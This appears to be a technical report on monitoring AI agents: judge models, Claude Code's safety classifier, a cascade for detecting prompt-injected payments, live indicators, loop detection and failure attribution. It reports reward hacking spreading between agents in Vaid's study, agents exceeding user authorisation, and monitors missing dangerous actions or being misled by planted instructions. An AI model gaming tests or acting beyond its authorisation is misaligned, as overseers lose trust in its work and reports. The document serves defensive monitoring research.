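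Rahman and colleagues tested six judges on Traverse, a benchmark with much longer runs. The judges had to find the first mistake, which is more difficult than judging one given step:

| Benchmark | Average length | Best judge | First error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench | 9 steps | Gemini 3 Flash | 65.8% |
| TELBench | 12 segments | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with DRIFT | 24.1% |
| Traverse, science | 10 steps | GPT-5.5 | 63.2% |
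| Traverse, software | 28 steps | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% |
| Traverse, computer use | 33 steps | GPT-5.5 | 32.3% |

The AgentProcessBench figure also counts a judge as correct when it flags nothing in a flawless run, whereas the Traverse figures cover only runs with a mistake. On Traverse's software runs, the best judges located the first mistake to within three steps almost half the time. Newer models may do better on all these tests.

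A small model trained for the job may also beat a large general one. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter judge, on labelled runs. Scout and Gemini 3.1 Pro each chose the best attempt from the same set of attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Scout's choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Gemini's. Both models were ranking whole runs, so the result doesn't show how well they check a single step.

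### False alarms in long runs

A judge that rarely flags a good step can still flag most good runs. Suppose it wrongly flags 3% of good steps, and its mistakes are independent. The probability that a flawless 40-step run gets at least one flag is:

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.70

So the judge would flag about 70% of flawless runs. To flag no more than 5% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% per step.

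The 3% in this example is realistic. On Traverse's software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the faulty runs, but only 61% of the runs it flagged were faulty. Given the number of runs of each kind, it must have flagged about 55% of the flawless ones. An independent 2.8% chance of a false alarm at each step would produce that rate over 28 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the flawless runs but missed 68% of the faulty ones.

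Most flags can be wrong even if the judge catches most errors. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong, and the judge catches 80% of them and still flags 3% of good steps. In 10,000 steps, it correctly flags 80 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags 297 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 80 of the 377 flags are right, or about one in five. The result depends heavily on how common errors are:

| Share of steps that are wrong | Share of flags that are right |
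|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 5% | 58% |

As an agent improves, a larger share of the judge's flags will be false alarms, even if the judge hasn't changed. Engineers may then start to ignore the judge.

In practice, false alarms aren't independent, because a judge that wrongly flags a certain kind of step will do so in run after run. If the false-alarm rate averages 3% per step, the share of flawless 40-step runs that get a flag could in principle be anywhere from 3% to 100%. The team should therefore measure this share directly on complete runs.

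Real errors also cluster, which can help. In Traverse's software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If 1% of steps were wrong overall and errors clustered to this degree, about three in four pairs of consecutive flags from the same judge would include at least one real error, as long as false alarms didn't cluster too. But waiting for a second flag wouldn't protect a payment, because the money would already have been sent.

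Before an irreversible action, the judge can instead check the same action twice. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a second pass reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic measured both versions:

| | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
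| Real unauthorised actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data thefts missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If false alarms were independent, the first pass alone would interrupt 97% of harmless runs with 40 judged actions, and both passes together would interrupt 15%. However, adding the second pass makes the judge miss more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

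### Errors that the judge and the agent share

A judge that catches 80% of errors in a labelled sample may catch far fewer of a particular agent's errors if the judge and the agent tend to misread the same things. The risk is greatest when they are the same model. Direct measurements of this overlap are hard to find. The closest evidence in Traverse is on agents checking their own work. Without an error message, they noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. A fresh copy of the model with a good rubric might do better, since it hasn't already acted on the mistake.

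Using a different model as the judge is a sensible but partial precaution. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B come from different companies, yet both marked too many steps correct on AgentProcessBench. A team should compare candidate judges on its own agent's known errors and choose one that catches errors the agent's model misses.

Using a different model as the judge doesn't help if it relies on the same faulty evidence as the agent. A judge using DRIFT could find direct support in the retrieved policy for the claim that the shop allows refunds for 60 days. It would need the register of current policies to find the mistake. More elaborate software around the judge helps little without new evidence. On TELBench, running GPT-5.4 inside coding agents with the same text as input raised its F1 only from 33.9 to 34.5 with Codex and 37.7 with Claude Code. A judge with tools could itself follow planted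 instructions, so it should be able to read records but not change them.

People can check a sample of the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include steps the judge passed, because those are where any errors it missed will be. If 1% of steps are wrong and the judge misses a fifth of those, only about one in 480 of the passed steps contains an error, so reviewers would need a large random sample to find many of them. They can use their time better by concentrating on risky steps such as payments. The team can also plant known errors, for example by putting the 60-day policy into a copy of a good trace, and count how many the judge catches.

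Human decisions are also an imperfect standard. Users of Claude Code approved 93% of the actions it asked them about, and Anthropic warns that people stop paying attention after many such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* suggests that the judge led to fewer harmful actions than manual approval did. That comparison used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, and a model graded the harm, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly chosen sessions graded by humans.

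### Sending only the hard cases to the judge

In a cascade, checks that take little compute decide the clear cases, and only the rest go to the judge. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Fixed rules allow edits inside the user's project and tools that can't change anything, such as file searches. The judge handles most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

Agent-Sentry is a cascade for detecting hijacked actions, and Sequeira and Iqbal measured both its speed and its accuracy. Before the agent takes an action with outside effects, such as sending money or an email, the system goes through up to three stages:

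1. A small trained classifier looks at the sequence of tool calls and the source of each argument. It allows the action, blocks it or leaves it undecided.
2. For an undecided action, a fixed rule checks sensitive values, such as account numbers, against a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the action only if the values are on the list and come from trusted sources.
3. A judge model decides the remaining cases. It receives the user's request, the proposed call, the source of each argument, a few earlier calls and short excerpts from any untrusted text that supplied a value.

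For example, if a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number in the file may be new to the system. The first two stages can't determine whether the number belongs to the real bill or to an attacker. The judge checks whether it comes from the ordinary contents of the bill or from a suspicious instruction such as "use this account instead".

A judge call took 1.2 seconds on average, but only 3.1% of action decisions needed one. Since a run contained about two such actions, checking every action with the judge would have added 2.4 seconds per run. The cascade added an average of 0.073 seconds. Its accuracy depended heavily on the test:

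| Version | Test | Decisions by the judge | Good runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier first | The paper's own benchmark | 3.1% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Hand-designed rules first | The paper's own benchmark | 31.0% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Judge alone, tuned prompt | The paper's own benchmark | 100% | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Trained classifier first | Tasks from two other benchmarks | Not given | 64.4% | 90.9% |

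The judge alone was about as accurate as the full cascade on the paper's own benchmark, so the cascade's clearest gain there was speed. Sequeira and Iqbal also argue that attackers can manipulate a judge model through text, which the classifier doesn't take as input.

On tasks from the other two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the system blocked more than a third of the good runs. Requests in those tasks often referred the agent to a document for important details, such as the payee, while the classifier had been trained on requests that usually included at least one such detail. The version with hand-designed rules did better on these tasks, allowing 79.1% of good runs and blocking 95.0% of attacks. The figures in the paper's abstract, 95.1% of good runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked, come from rules that Sequeira and Iqbal fitted and tested on the same runs, so they don't show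 how well the system would work on new ones. A team should therefore test a cascade on its own agent's runs, including kinds of request that were not in the training data.

Even a system with the best result in the table would produce many false alarms in normal use. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, and the system blocked 96.8% of attacks and 3.6% of good runs, only about one in 38 blocked runs would contain an attack.

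A cascade also can't catch a bad action that the classifier allows, because the judge never receives it. The team should therefore send the judge a random sample of allowed actions. The classifier partly relies on the agent's own report of where each value came from, and the software can check only some of these reports against the source text. The judge may accept a forged invoice that looks genuine and contains no suspicious instruction. Because the system looks for hijacked actions, it would probably have allowed the original $120 refund, which was an ordinary mistake based on an old policy from the shop's own document store.

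The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after a block. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for the block and lets it look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops and asks the user. A payment blocked for the refund agent could go to an employee, along with the judge's verdict and the words the judge quoted from the customer's email.

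## Monitoring live runs with measurements and alerts

A check or a judge decides whether one step in one run is acceptable, but some problems show up only when a team counts results over many runs. If a payment tool's error rate rises from 2% to 6%, each failed run still looks normal to an engineer reading its trace, because a few payments always fail.

### Indicators for each component

An indicator is a number computed from the spans of many runs, usually over an hour or a day. A team could start with these:

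| Component | Indicator | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Steps per task | Steps in all runs ÷ completed tasks |
| | Plan revisions | Revisions ÷ runs |
| Search module | Empty results | Searches that found nothing ÷ all searches |
| | Stale results | Searches that passed on a replaced document ÷ searches that passed on any document |
| Memory | Notes without a source | Reads of such notes ÷ all reads |
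| | Age of notes | Median age of the notes read |
| Tools | Errors | Failed attempts ÷ all attempts, for each tool and cause |
| | Retries | Calls with more than one attempt ÷ all calls |
| Policy module | Failed checks | Outputs that failed a check on the first attempt ÷ all outputs |
| | Approvals | Approved refunds ÷ all decisions |
| Sub-agents | Bounced handoffs | Tasks that came back unfinished ÷ all handoffs |
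| | Waiting time | Median time from sending a task to starting it |
| Human approval | Overrides | Requests that a person refused or edited ÷ all requests |
| | Answer time | Median time a person took to answer |
| Whole run | Tokens per task | Tokens in all runs ÷ completed tasks |
| | Reopened tasks | Tasks that a customer or employee reopened ÷ completed tasks |

Steps and tokens per task should include the failed runs. Otherwise an agent that gives up early looks efficient.

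The same problem can change mean and median token use by very different amounts. If 2% of runs get stuck in a loop and use ten times the usual number of tokens, the mean rises by 18% while the median hardly changes. The 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of runs exceed, would be about ten times higher.

A drop in a measurement can also be a warning. If the tool error rate falls to zero overnight, the tracing may have stopped recording errors. If people start approving every request within two seconds, they have probably stopped reading the requests.

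Most of these numbers measure how the agent worked, not whether the result was good. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor, the code editor, also tracks what happens to its agent's work afterwards. Its "keep rate" is the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's project after a fixed time. A language model also reads the user's next message for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to another feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report. For the refund agent, a similar measure would be the share of customers who write again about the same order.

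### Catching the refund fault

The search in the refund example used an index dated 1 December 2026. Suppose the shop had rebuilt the index that day and accidentally let replaced documents back in. With about 200 policy searches a day, the stale-result rate might look like this:

| Date | Searches | Passed on a replaced policy | Stale results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November | 204 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 November | 197 | 0 | 0% |
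| 1 December | 201 | 78 | 39% |
| 2 December | 199 | 82 | 41% |
| 3 December | 203 | 80 | 39% |

An alert set at 1% would go off on 1 December, two days before the agent paid out the $120 and about a month before the accountant questioned it. Grouping the stale results by index version would show that they all came from the new index. An engineer could then open the trace for any of those results to see which documents the search had ranked first.

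The approval rate would be much less useful here than a measurement at the search module, two steps earlier, where the fault would be obvious. Suppose the shop normally approves 70% of 200 requests a day. The old policy affects only orders between 31 and 60 days old. If these make up 5% of requests, about 80 stale searches a day lead to only four wrong refunds, which raises the approval rate by 2 percentage points. That rise would be hard to notice because the rate normally varies by about 3 points from day to day.

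Like the version rule, this indicator depends on someone recording when the shop replaced the policy.

Amazon traced one outage of its shopping site to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says the outage grew as large as it did because its systems let one team's mistake spread too far, and that none of the incidents it reviewed involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting about them.

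### Fixed thresholds and baselines

A fixed threshold suits events that should never happen, such as a payment without an approval. Cursor treats every unknown tool error as a bug in its own software and sends an alert when any tool's rate of these errors passes a fixed limit.

Other errors are part of normal work. A coding agent will sometimes try to open a file that doesn't exist, and a web search service will sometimes be down. Cursor sorts these expected errors by cause and compares each rate with its usual level, or baseline. Heule and Katz compute a separate baseline for each tool and model, because models make mistakes with tools at different rates. They report that Cursor cut unexpected tool errors by a factor of ten within a few months in 2026. That drop doesn't measure the effect of the alerts alone, because the effort also included a weekly automated search of the logs and many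 bug fixes.

A simple rule for such an alert uses the usual error rate p and the number of calls n in the period:

alert if the observed rate > p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a tool usually fails 4% of the time, the alert goes off at 5.3% when there are 2,000 calls a day, but only at 12.3% when there are 50, so a rarely used tool's failure rate needs to be measured over a longer period, such as a week. If errors are independent, chance alone triggers the alert about once in 740 periods. A team that checks 120 such rates every day would get a false alarm roughly every six days, and more often in practice because outages and sales cause bursts of errors.

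Separate baselines for each model matter because a change in how calls are divided among the models can look like a fault. Suppose one model fails 2% of its tool calls and another fails 8%. If the second model's share of the calls grows from 20% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 3.2% to 5%, although neither model has become worse. Separate baselines for each prompt version matter for the same reason.

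Week-to-week comparisons can miss a slow decline in performance. An error rate that grows by 5% of its own value each week never jumps noticeably, yet it doubles in about 14 weeks. The team should also compare current figures with a fixed reference, such as the first week after a release that worked well.

For planned changes, it's better to run the old and new versions side by side on live traffic, since both then serve the same customers on the same days. Cursor tested a more expensive model for summarising long conversations this way, and dropped it because the agent's work barely improved.

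### Detecting loops

An agent can be stuck in a loop without ever producing an error. It might search for "refund policy", then "refund rules", then "policy on refunds", and get the same document each time. Counting calls to the same tool isn't enough to detect this, because an agent that reads ten different orders also calls the same tool ten times.

George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, combined the pattern of calls with the content of the results. Their detector works in three stages:

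1. It puts the spans of a run in order of time and counts every sequence of three or more operations that occurs more than once.
2. It marks the run as suspicious if some sequence occurs much more often than the others, specifically more than half a standard deviation above the average count.
3. For suspicious runs, it converts the outputs of neighbouring spans into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If two outputs have a similarity above 0.83, where 1 means the vectors point the same way, it reports a loop.

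The test used 1,575 runs of an agent that answers questions about the stock market. Software errors and manual labelling identified 57 runs with a wasteful loop.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting calls between each pair of components | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Repeated sequences only | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similar content only | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Repeated sequences, then similar content | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

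The combined method found about 49 of the 57 loops and raised about 30 false alarms. Content alone did badly, partly because the price histories of two companies look alike as vectors, so an agent comparing two shares seemed to be repeating itself. The abstract compares the combined method with the weakest way of analysing calls, which scored 0.08, but repeated sequences, which scored 0.45, are a fairer comparison. George and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best results on these same runs, so the detector would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

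Loop detection is much weaker as a general test for failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested several detectors on 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench, 596 of which had failed. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

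| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Loop detection (calls and content) | 0.67 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Unusual internal activity in the model | 0.79 |

Counting steps did slightly better than looking for loops. In most failures the agent stopped too early, which it can do without repeating anything. But the step count was far more useful for airline tasks (0.77) than for retail tasks (0.59), so a team needs a separate baseline for each kind of task.

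The best detector compares the model's internal activity before each step with the average from successful runs, and scores the run by its most unusual step. It needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as an online service don't normally provide. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to choose runs for people to review, because most of its flags will be wrong when failures are rare.

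They also found that a detector can stop working when the customers change. A detector that compared the text of each run with that of successful runs scored 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer, but 0.55 when a different model did. A shop that expands into a new country could have the same problem, so it should re-test its detectors on runs with known outcomes.

### Alerts during a run

An alert that arrives after a run has ended is too late to help that run's customer, though it can help later ones. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,794 runs of coding agents and found that failures typically began early and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. It recommends monitoring the course of each run as well as its result.

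In *Agent System Operations*, Wang and colleagues measured how much early detection helps. They ran 32 tasks, such as updating an order, three times each, and planted a mistake in 72 of the 96 runs. Some mistakes did permanent harm because the system kept a record of every change made to a wrong order.

| | Correct final result | No unsafe action | Both | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 8.0 |
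| Repair after the run | 99.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.1 |
| Detection and repair during the run | 97.9% | 87.5% | 85.4% | 12.5 |

Repairing the result afterwards fixed nearly every order but couldn't undo the unsafe actions. Stopping the agent during the run prevented most of those actions and took fewer steps. This benefit of stopping early is a more reliable finding than the detector's accuracy. The detector caught all 72 planted mistakes and raised no false alarms in the 24 clean runs, but detectors usually do much worse on natural failures.

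### How Claude Code got worse in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the model:

| In effect | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Less reasoning by default, to shorten long delays | Users found the agent less intelligent |
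| 26 March to 10 April | Deletion of old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had taken its earlier actions |
| 16 April to 20 April | An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers | Worse code, with a 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic knowingly accepted a trade-off in the first change. Its tests had shown a slight loss of intelligence, but it underestimated how much users would mind. Its tests did not catch the problems with the other two changes. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the word limits, and the deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as automated tests.

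Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. The company's own use of the product and its evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. The deletion bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming it took over a week.

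Anthropic might have found the bug sooner with a more specific indicator. Deleting the reasoning also stopped the service from reusing stored work from the previous turn, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. If the company had compared the amount of reused work in sessions with and without an idle hour, it would probably have noticed the difference.

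One customer did find a change in its own logs. Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chip maker AMD, analysed 6,852 sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. According to Claw Times, which cites The Register, the number of times the agent read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to two. A script that detected the agent stopping too early or avoiding responsibility found no cases before 8 March, then an average of ten a day until the end of the month. That increase began before the deletion bug existed, so the bug can't have started it. The data come from one group with demanding work, but any team with tool spans could compute reads per edit as an indicator.

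LeadDev points out that Anthropic published its account about seven weeks after the first change. The company promised to have more staff use the same version as the public, and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the agent less intelligent. Gradual releases should help live monitoring most, because users who don't yet have the change serve as a comparison group.

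Faults that cause malformed replies or trouble with tool calls should be easier to detect, because they can show up in format checks and tool error rates. According to Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, an update to the software that runs Anthropic's models degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025, and the symptoms included both of these problems.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

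Agents that read one another's work can also copy bad behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. Vaid instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

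Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round and 64 to submit honest code. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, 11% of the remaining agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest.

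That comparison doesn't prove that the neighbours caused the cheating, because nobody assigned cheating neighbours at random after the first one. A smaller experiment that varied only the shared record of past work gives stronger evidence. Adding one cheat marked as accepted raised the share of cheaters from 44% to 96%. The tendency also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs that showed it an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may be very different in other work.

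Measurements of each agent separately can easily miss this. A test of one agent before release would show the 7% rate. In live use, the cheating code passes the visible tests, so the rate of failed checks goes down and the agents seem to be improving. The average over all agents also changes slowly. If one agent in 256 cheats and six others see its work, at Vaid's rates about three of those six will cheat, along with five of the other 249. That makes the rate among these 255 agents 3%, hardly more than the usual 2%.

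To detect the spread, the team has to record whose work each agent read. It can then compare the rate of bad outputs among agents that had read a known bad output with the rate among those that hadn't. In Vaid's networks, the rate was 22 times as high among agents that had read one. A shop whose refund agents share notes could check each note the same way, by comparing the rate of wrong approvals in runs that used it with the rate in other runs.

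Rejecting a bad output doesn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer accepted only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, and held the cheating rate in the large networks to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the shared record also helps. Removing it seems sensible in the meantime, as long as the team keeps a copy to investigate.

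### How many teams monitor their agents

Reliable figures on how many teams trace every step or check live traffic are hard to find, but there is better evidence that agents are in real use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents. Of the 111 who gave their system's stage of development, 82% said it was in production or a pilot. Of the 35 who reported user numbers, about a quarter had between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day.

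*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) asked 37 practitioners in seven organisations what they monitor. The practitioners recorded information about both the system and its surroundings, such as customer groups and business results. These findings come from group discussions about machine learning in general, so they can't show what share of agent teams do the same.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang et al.) cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, but only 21% said they had mature governance for them. Governance covers much more than monitoring, and the companies rated themselves, so the 21% is only a rough guide to how common monitoring is.

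Some teams may lack the tools to monitor live runs. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) examined Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, and found no tracing, no record of each agent's token use, no error-rate dashboards and no alerts for unusual behaviour. Developers had to request recent log entries repeatedly and search them by eye, and the platform kept no older entries for comparison.

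## Finding the step that caused a failure

After an alert or complaint flags a failed run, an engineer has to work out which step to fix. Doing this by hand is slow. In *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), people read 170 failed runs and marked where each went wrong, which took an average of 22 minutes per run and 62.5 hours in total. Software can do part of this work, but its answer depends on what counts as the decisive step, and researchers disagree about that.

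### Competing definitions

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, chose the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run:

decisive step = the smallest i for which correcting step i turns the failure into a success

In the refund run, correcting step 2 would have given the agent the 30-day policy, and it would have refused the refund. Correcting the decision at step 4 would also have prevented the failure. Step 2 comes first, so the search module is responsible.

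Under the rule Chen and colleagues used for TraceElephant, the blame moves to the policy module at step 4 if the module was supposed to check that the policy was current. In that case, failure became inevitable only when the module missed the old date.

A third test uses only the state of the outside world. After each step, Naagarajan and Streif check whether correct actions from that point on could still produce the right database. In the refund run, this was possible until step 5, when the money left the shop.

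| Test | Step in the refund run | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest mistake whose correction saves the run | 2, search | Remove replaced policies from the index |
| Failure inevitable because a responsible checker missed the error | 4, policy module | Make the module check the version |
| Right final state no longer reachable | 5, payment | Add a final check before paying |

All three repairs are worth making, but the risk is repairing a component that did its job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar chain in which an out-of-date retrieval leads to a plausible but wrong plan, a worker agent carries out the plan, and a checker finds the defect late. Rewriting the worker's prompt would not help, because the worker correctly followed the plan it was given.

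In many failed runs, no step changes the outside world in a way that rules out success. Of the 596 failed customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined, only 66 contained a step after which the agent could no longer get the database into the correct state. In the other 530, the agent could still have completed the task when it stopped. Such a step occurred in 36% of the failed airline runs and 2% of the failed retail runs.

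The usual label for such a run is the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always close to the end. A rule that picked a step by its position alone could therefore match up to 96% of the labels in one group of runs. On runs with a real turning point, the same kind of rule scored 0.44 and random guessing scored 0.43, although that test had only 38 runs. A high attribution score means little without a comparison to a rule this simple.

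Other runs go wrong gradually. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates a coding agent's chance of success from different points in a run. In one run, the agent had lost 61% of its initial chance of success before the decisive step. In another, the point of no return came 35 steps before the step that the method marked as decisive.

A team can avoid much of this argument by recording more than one step. *Failure as a Process* marks three points: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. In its example, the error came at step 4 and a verification step exposed it at step 14. For the refund, the team would record step 2, step 5 and the accountant's query a month later.

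### Asking a model to read the log

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the step:

- With the whole log at once, the model reads everything in one prompt and names a step. It can compare early and late steps, but a long log may bury the important line.
- In the step-by-step method, the model gets one more step each time and decides whether the decisive mistake has just happened. The search stops at the first yes, so one false alarm ends it. If the model wrongly says yes to 3% of good steps, it reaches a mistake at step 30 only 41% of the time.
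- In binary search, the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then halves that part again until one step is left. A 32-step log takes five decisions. If each is right 85% of the time, the final answer is right 44% of the time. The first decision is often the hardest, because early mistakes tend to show late.

The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, with human labels for the agent and step that caused each failure. Methods from 2025 identified the correct agent in at most 53.5% of runs and the correct step in at most 14.2%.

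These scores look even worse compared with random guessing. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the two parts of the benchmark, 126 short logs and 58 logs of 5 to 130 steps. The table also includes Chen and colleagues' results on TraceElephant. The models, mainly GPT-4o, did not have the correct answer to the task.

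| Method | Who&When, short logs | Who&When, longer logs | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 15.9% | 5.2% | 22.7% |
| Step by step | 17.8% | 6.9% | 12.5% |
| Binary search | 16.6% | 6.9% | 9.1% |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | Not given |

On the short logs, all three methods did slightly worse than chance. No method was best everywhere, but using the whole log at once worked clearly better than the other methods on TraceElephant, whose logs also include each component's inputs.

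Newer models do much better. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, repeated the test on Who&When:

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, longer logs | Right step, longer logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
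| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |

The paper doesn't state how many logs it used for testing, but all its percentages are multiples of 1/63 for the short logs and 1/28 for the longer ones. That suggests 63 and 28 test cases, about half of each part of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 would then have found the right step in 32 of 63 short logs and 10 of 28 longer ones. With so few cases, its true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 63% on the short logs and from 21% to 54% on the longer ones. GPT-5.6 Terra leads on the short logs by one case, and Claude Opus 4.8 leads on the longer logs by one case. These differences are too small to rank the best models, but the table does show that they are far better than chance and find the responsible agent more often than the exact step.

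Some of the remaining errors may lie in the labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and doubted the label in 14. In nine of these, the agents made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, one agent told another to click a control that didn't exist, and the second clicked something unrelated without reporting the problem. In seven, including some already counted, the reviewers found no clear mistake at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones.

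The list of possible answers can also omit the real cause of a failure. In the dependability paper, Wang and colleagues found 25 Who&When runs in which the final answer came from a fallback in the harness. The benchmark attributes four of these failures to the orchestrator and 21 to some other agent. A diagnoser that correctly identified the harness as the cause would have scored zero on all 25.

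Small changes to the prompt can help a lot. Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a short reminder of the annotators' instructions. When GPT-4o also had the correct answers, these changes raised its step accuracy on the longer logs from 6% to 24%.

Changing the search can help even more. The method by Liao and colleagues starts at the wrong answer and traces information back through the run, noting where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where they corrected it. It also looks for loops where agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and the model then considers whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. With GPT-4o, the method found the right step in 50.0% of the short logs and 32.8% of the longer ones. Without the backward search, the scores fell to 13.5% and 1.7%. The method's fixed rules for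 dividing blame, for instance between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out, may suit this benchmark's labels better than another team's.

An engineer investigating the refund could do the same search by hand, following the recorded identifiers back from the payment to version 3 of the policy.

### Giving the model a list of broken rules

AgentRx, the system by Barke and colleagues, tests the run against rules before a judge model chooses a step. It works in four stages:

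1. It converts the log to a common format.
2. It derives constraints. Some come from the tool definitions and the company's policy and apply to every run. A model writes others as it goes through the run, based on the task and the steps so far.
3. It tests each constraint at every step where it applies, using code for exact comparisons and a model for questions of meaning. It lists each violation with the evidence.
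4. A judge model reads the run and the list, and names the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure. The judge can ignore a violation that the context excuses.

In one run, a shopping agent reported "11 available T-shirt options". AgentRx generated a constraint that counted the available shirts in the tool's reply, and the count showed that the agent's number was wrong. In the refund run, a constraint like the shop's version rule would be violated at step 2, and the evidence would be the date the old policy was replaced.

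The decisive step in this benchmark is the first failure from which the agents never recovered. This step sometimes differs from the one labeled in Who&When. In one run that appears in both benchmarks, the Who&When label marks a mistake by the web-browsing agent, but the orchestrator recovered by switching to an agent that reads files. The run failed only later, when an agent made up a file path.

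The 170 runs come from four groups of tasks. With GPT-5 as the judge, the list of violations changed step accuracy as follows:

| Tasks | Runs | Median steps | Judge alone | With violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (τ-bench) | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents (Flash) | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% |
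| Nine other task groups | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

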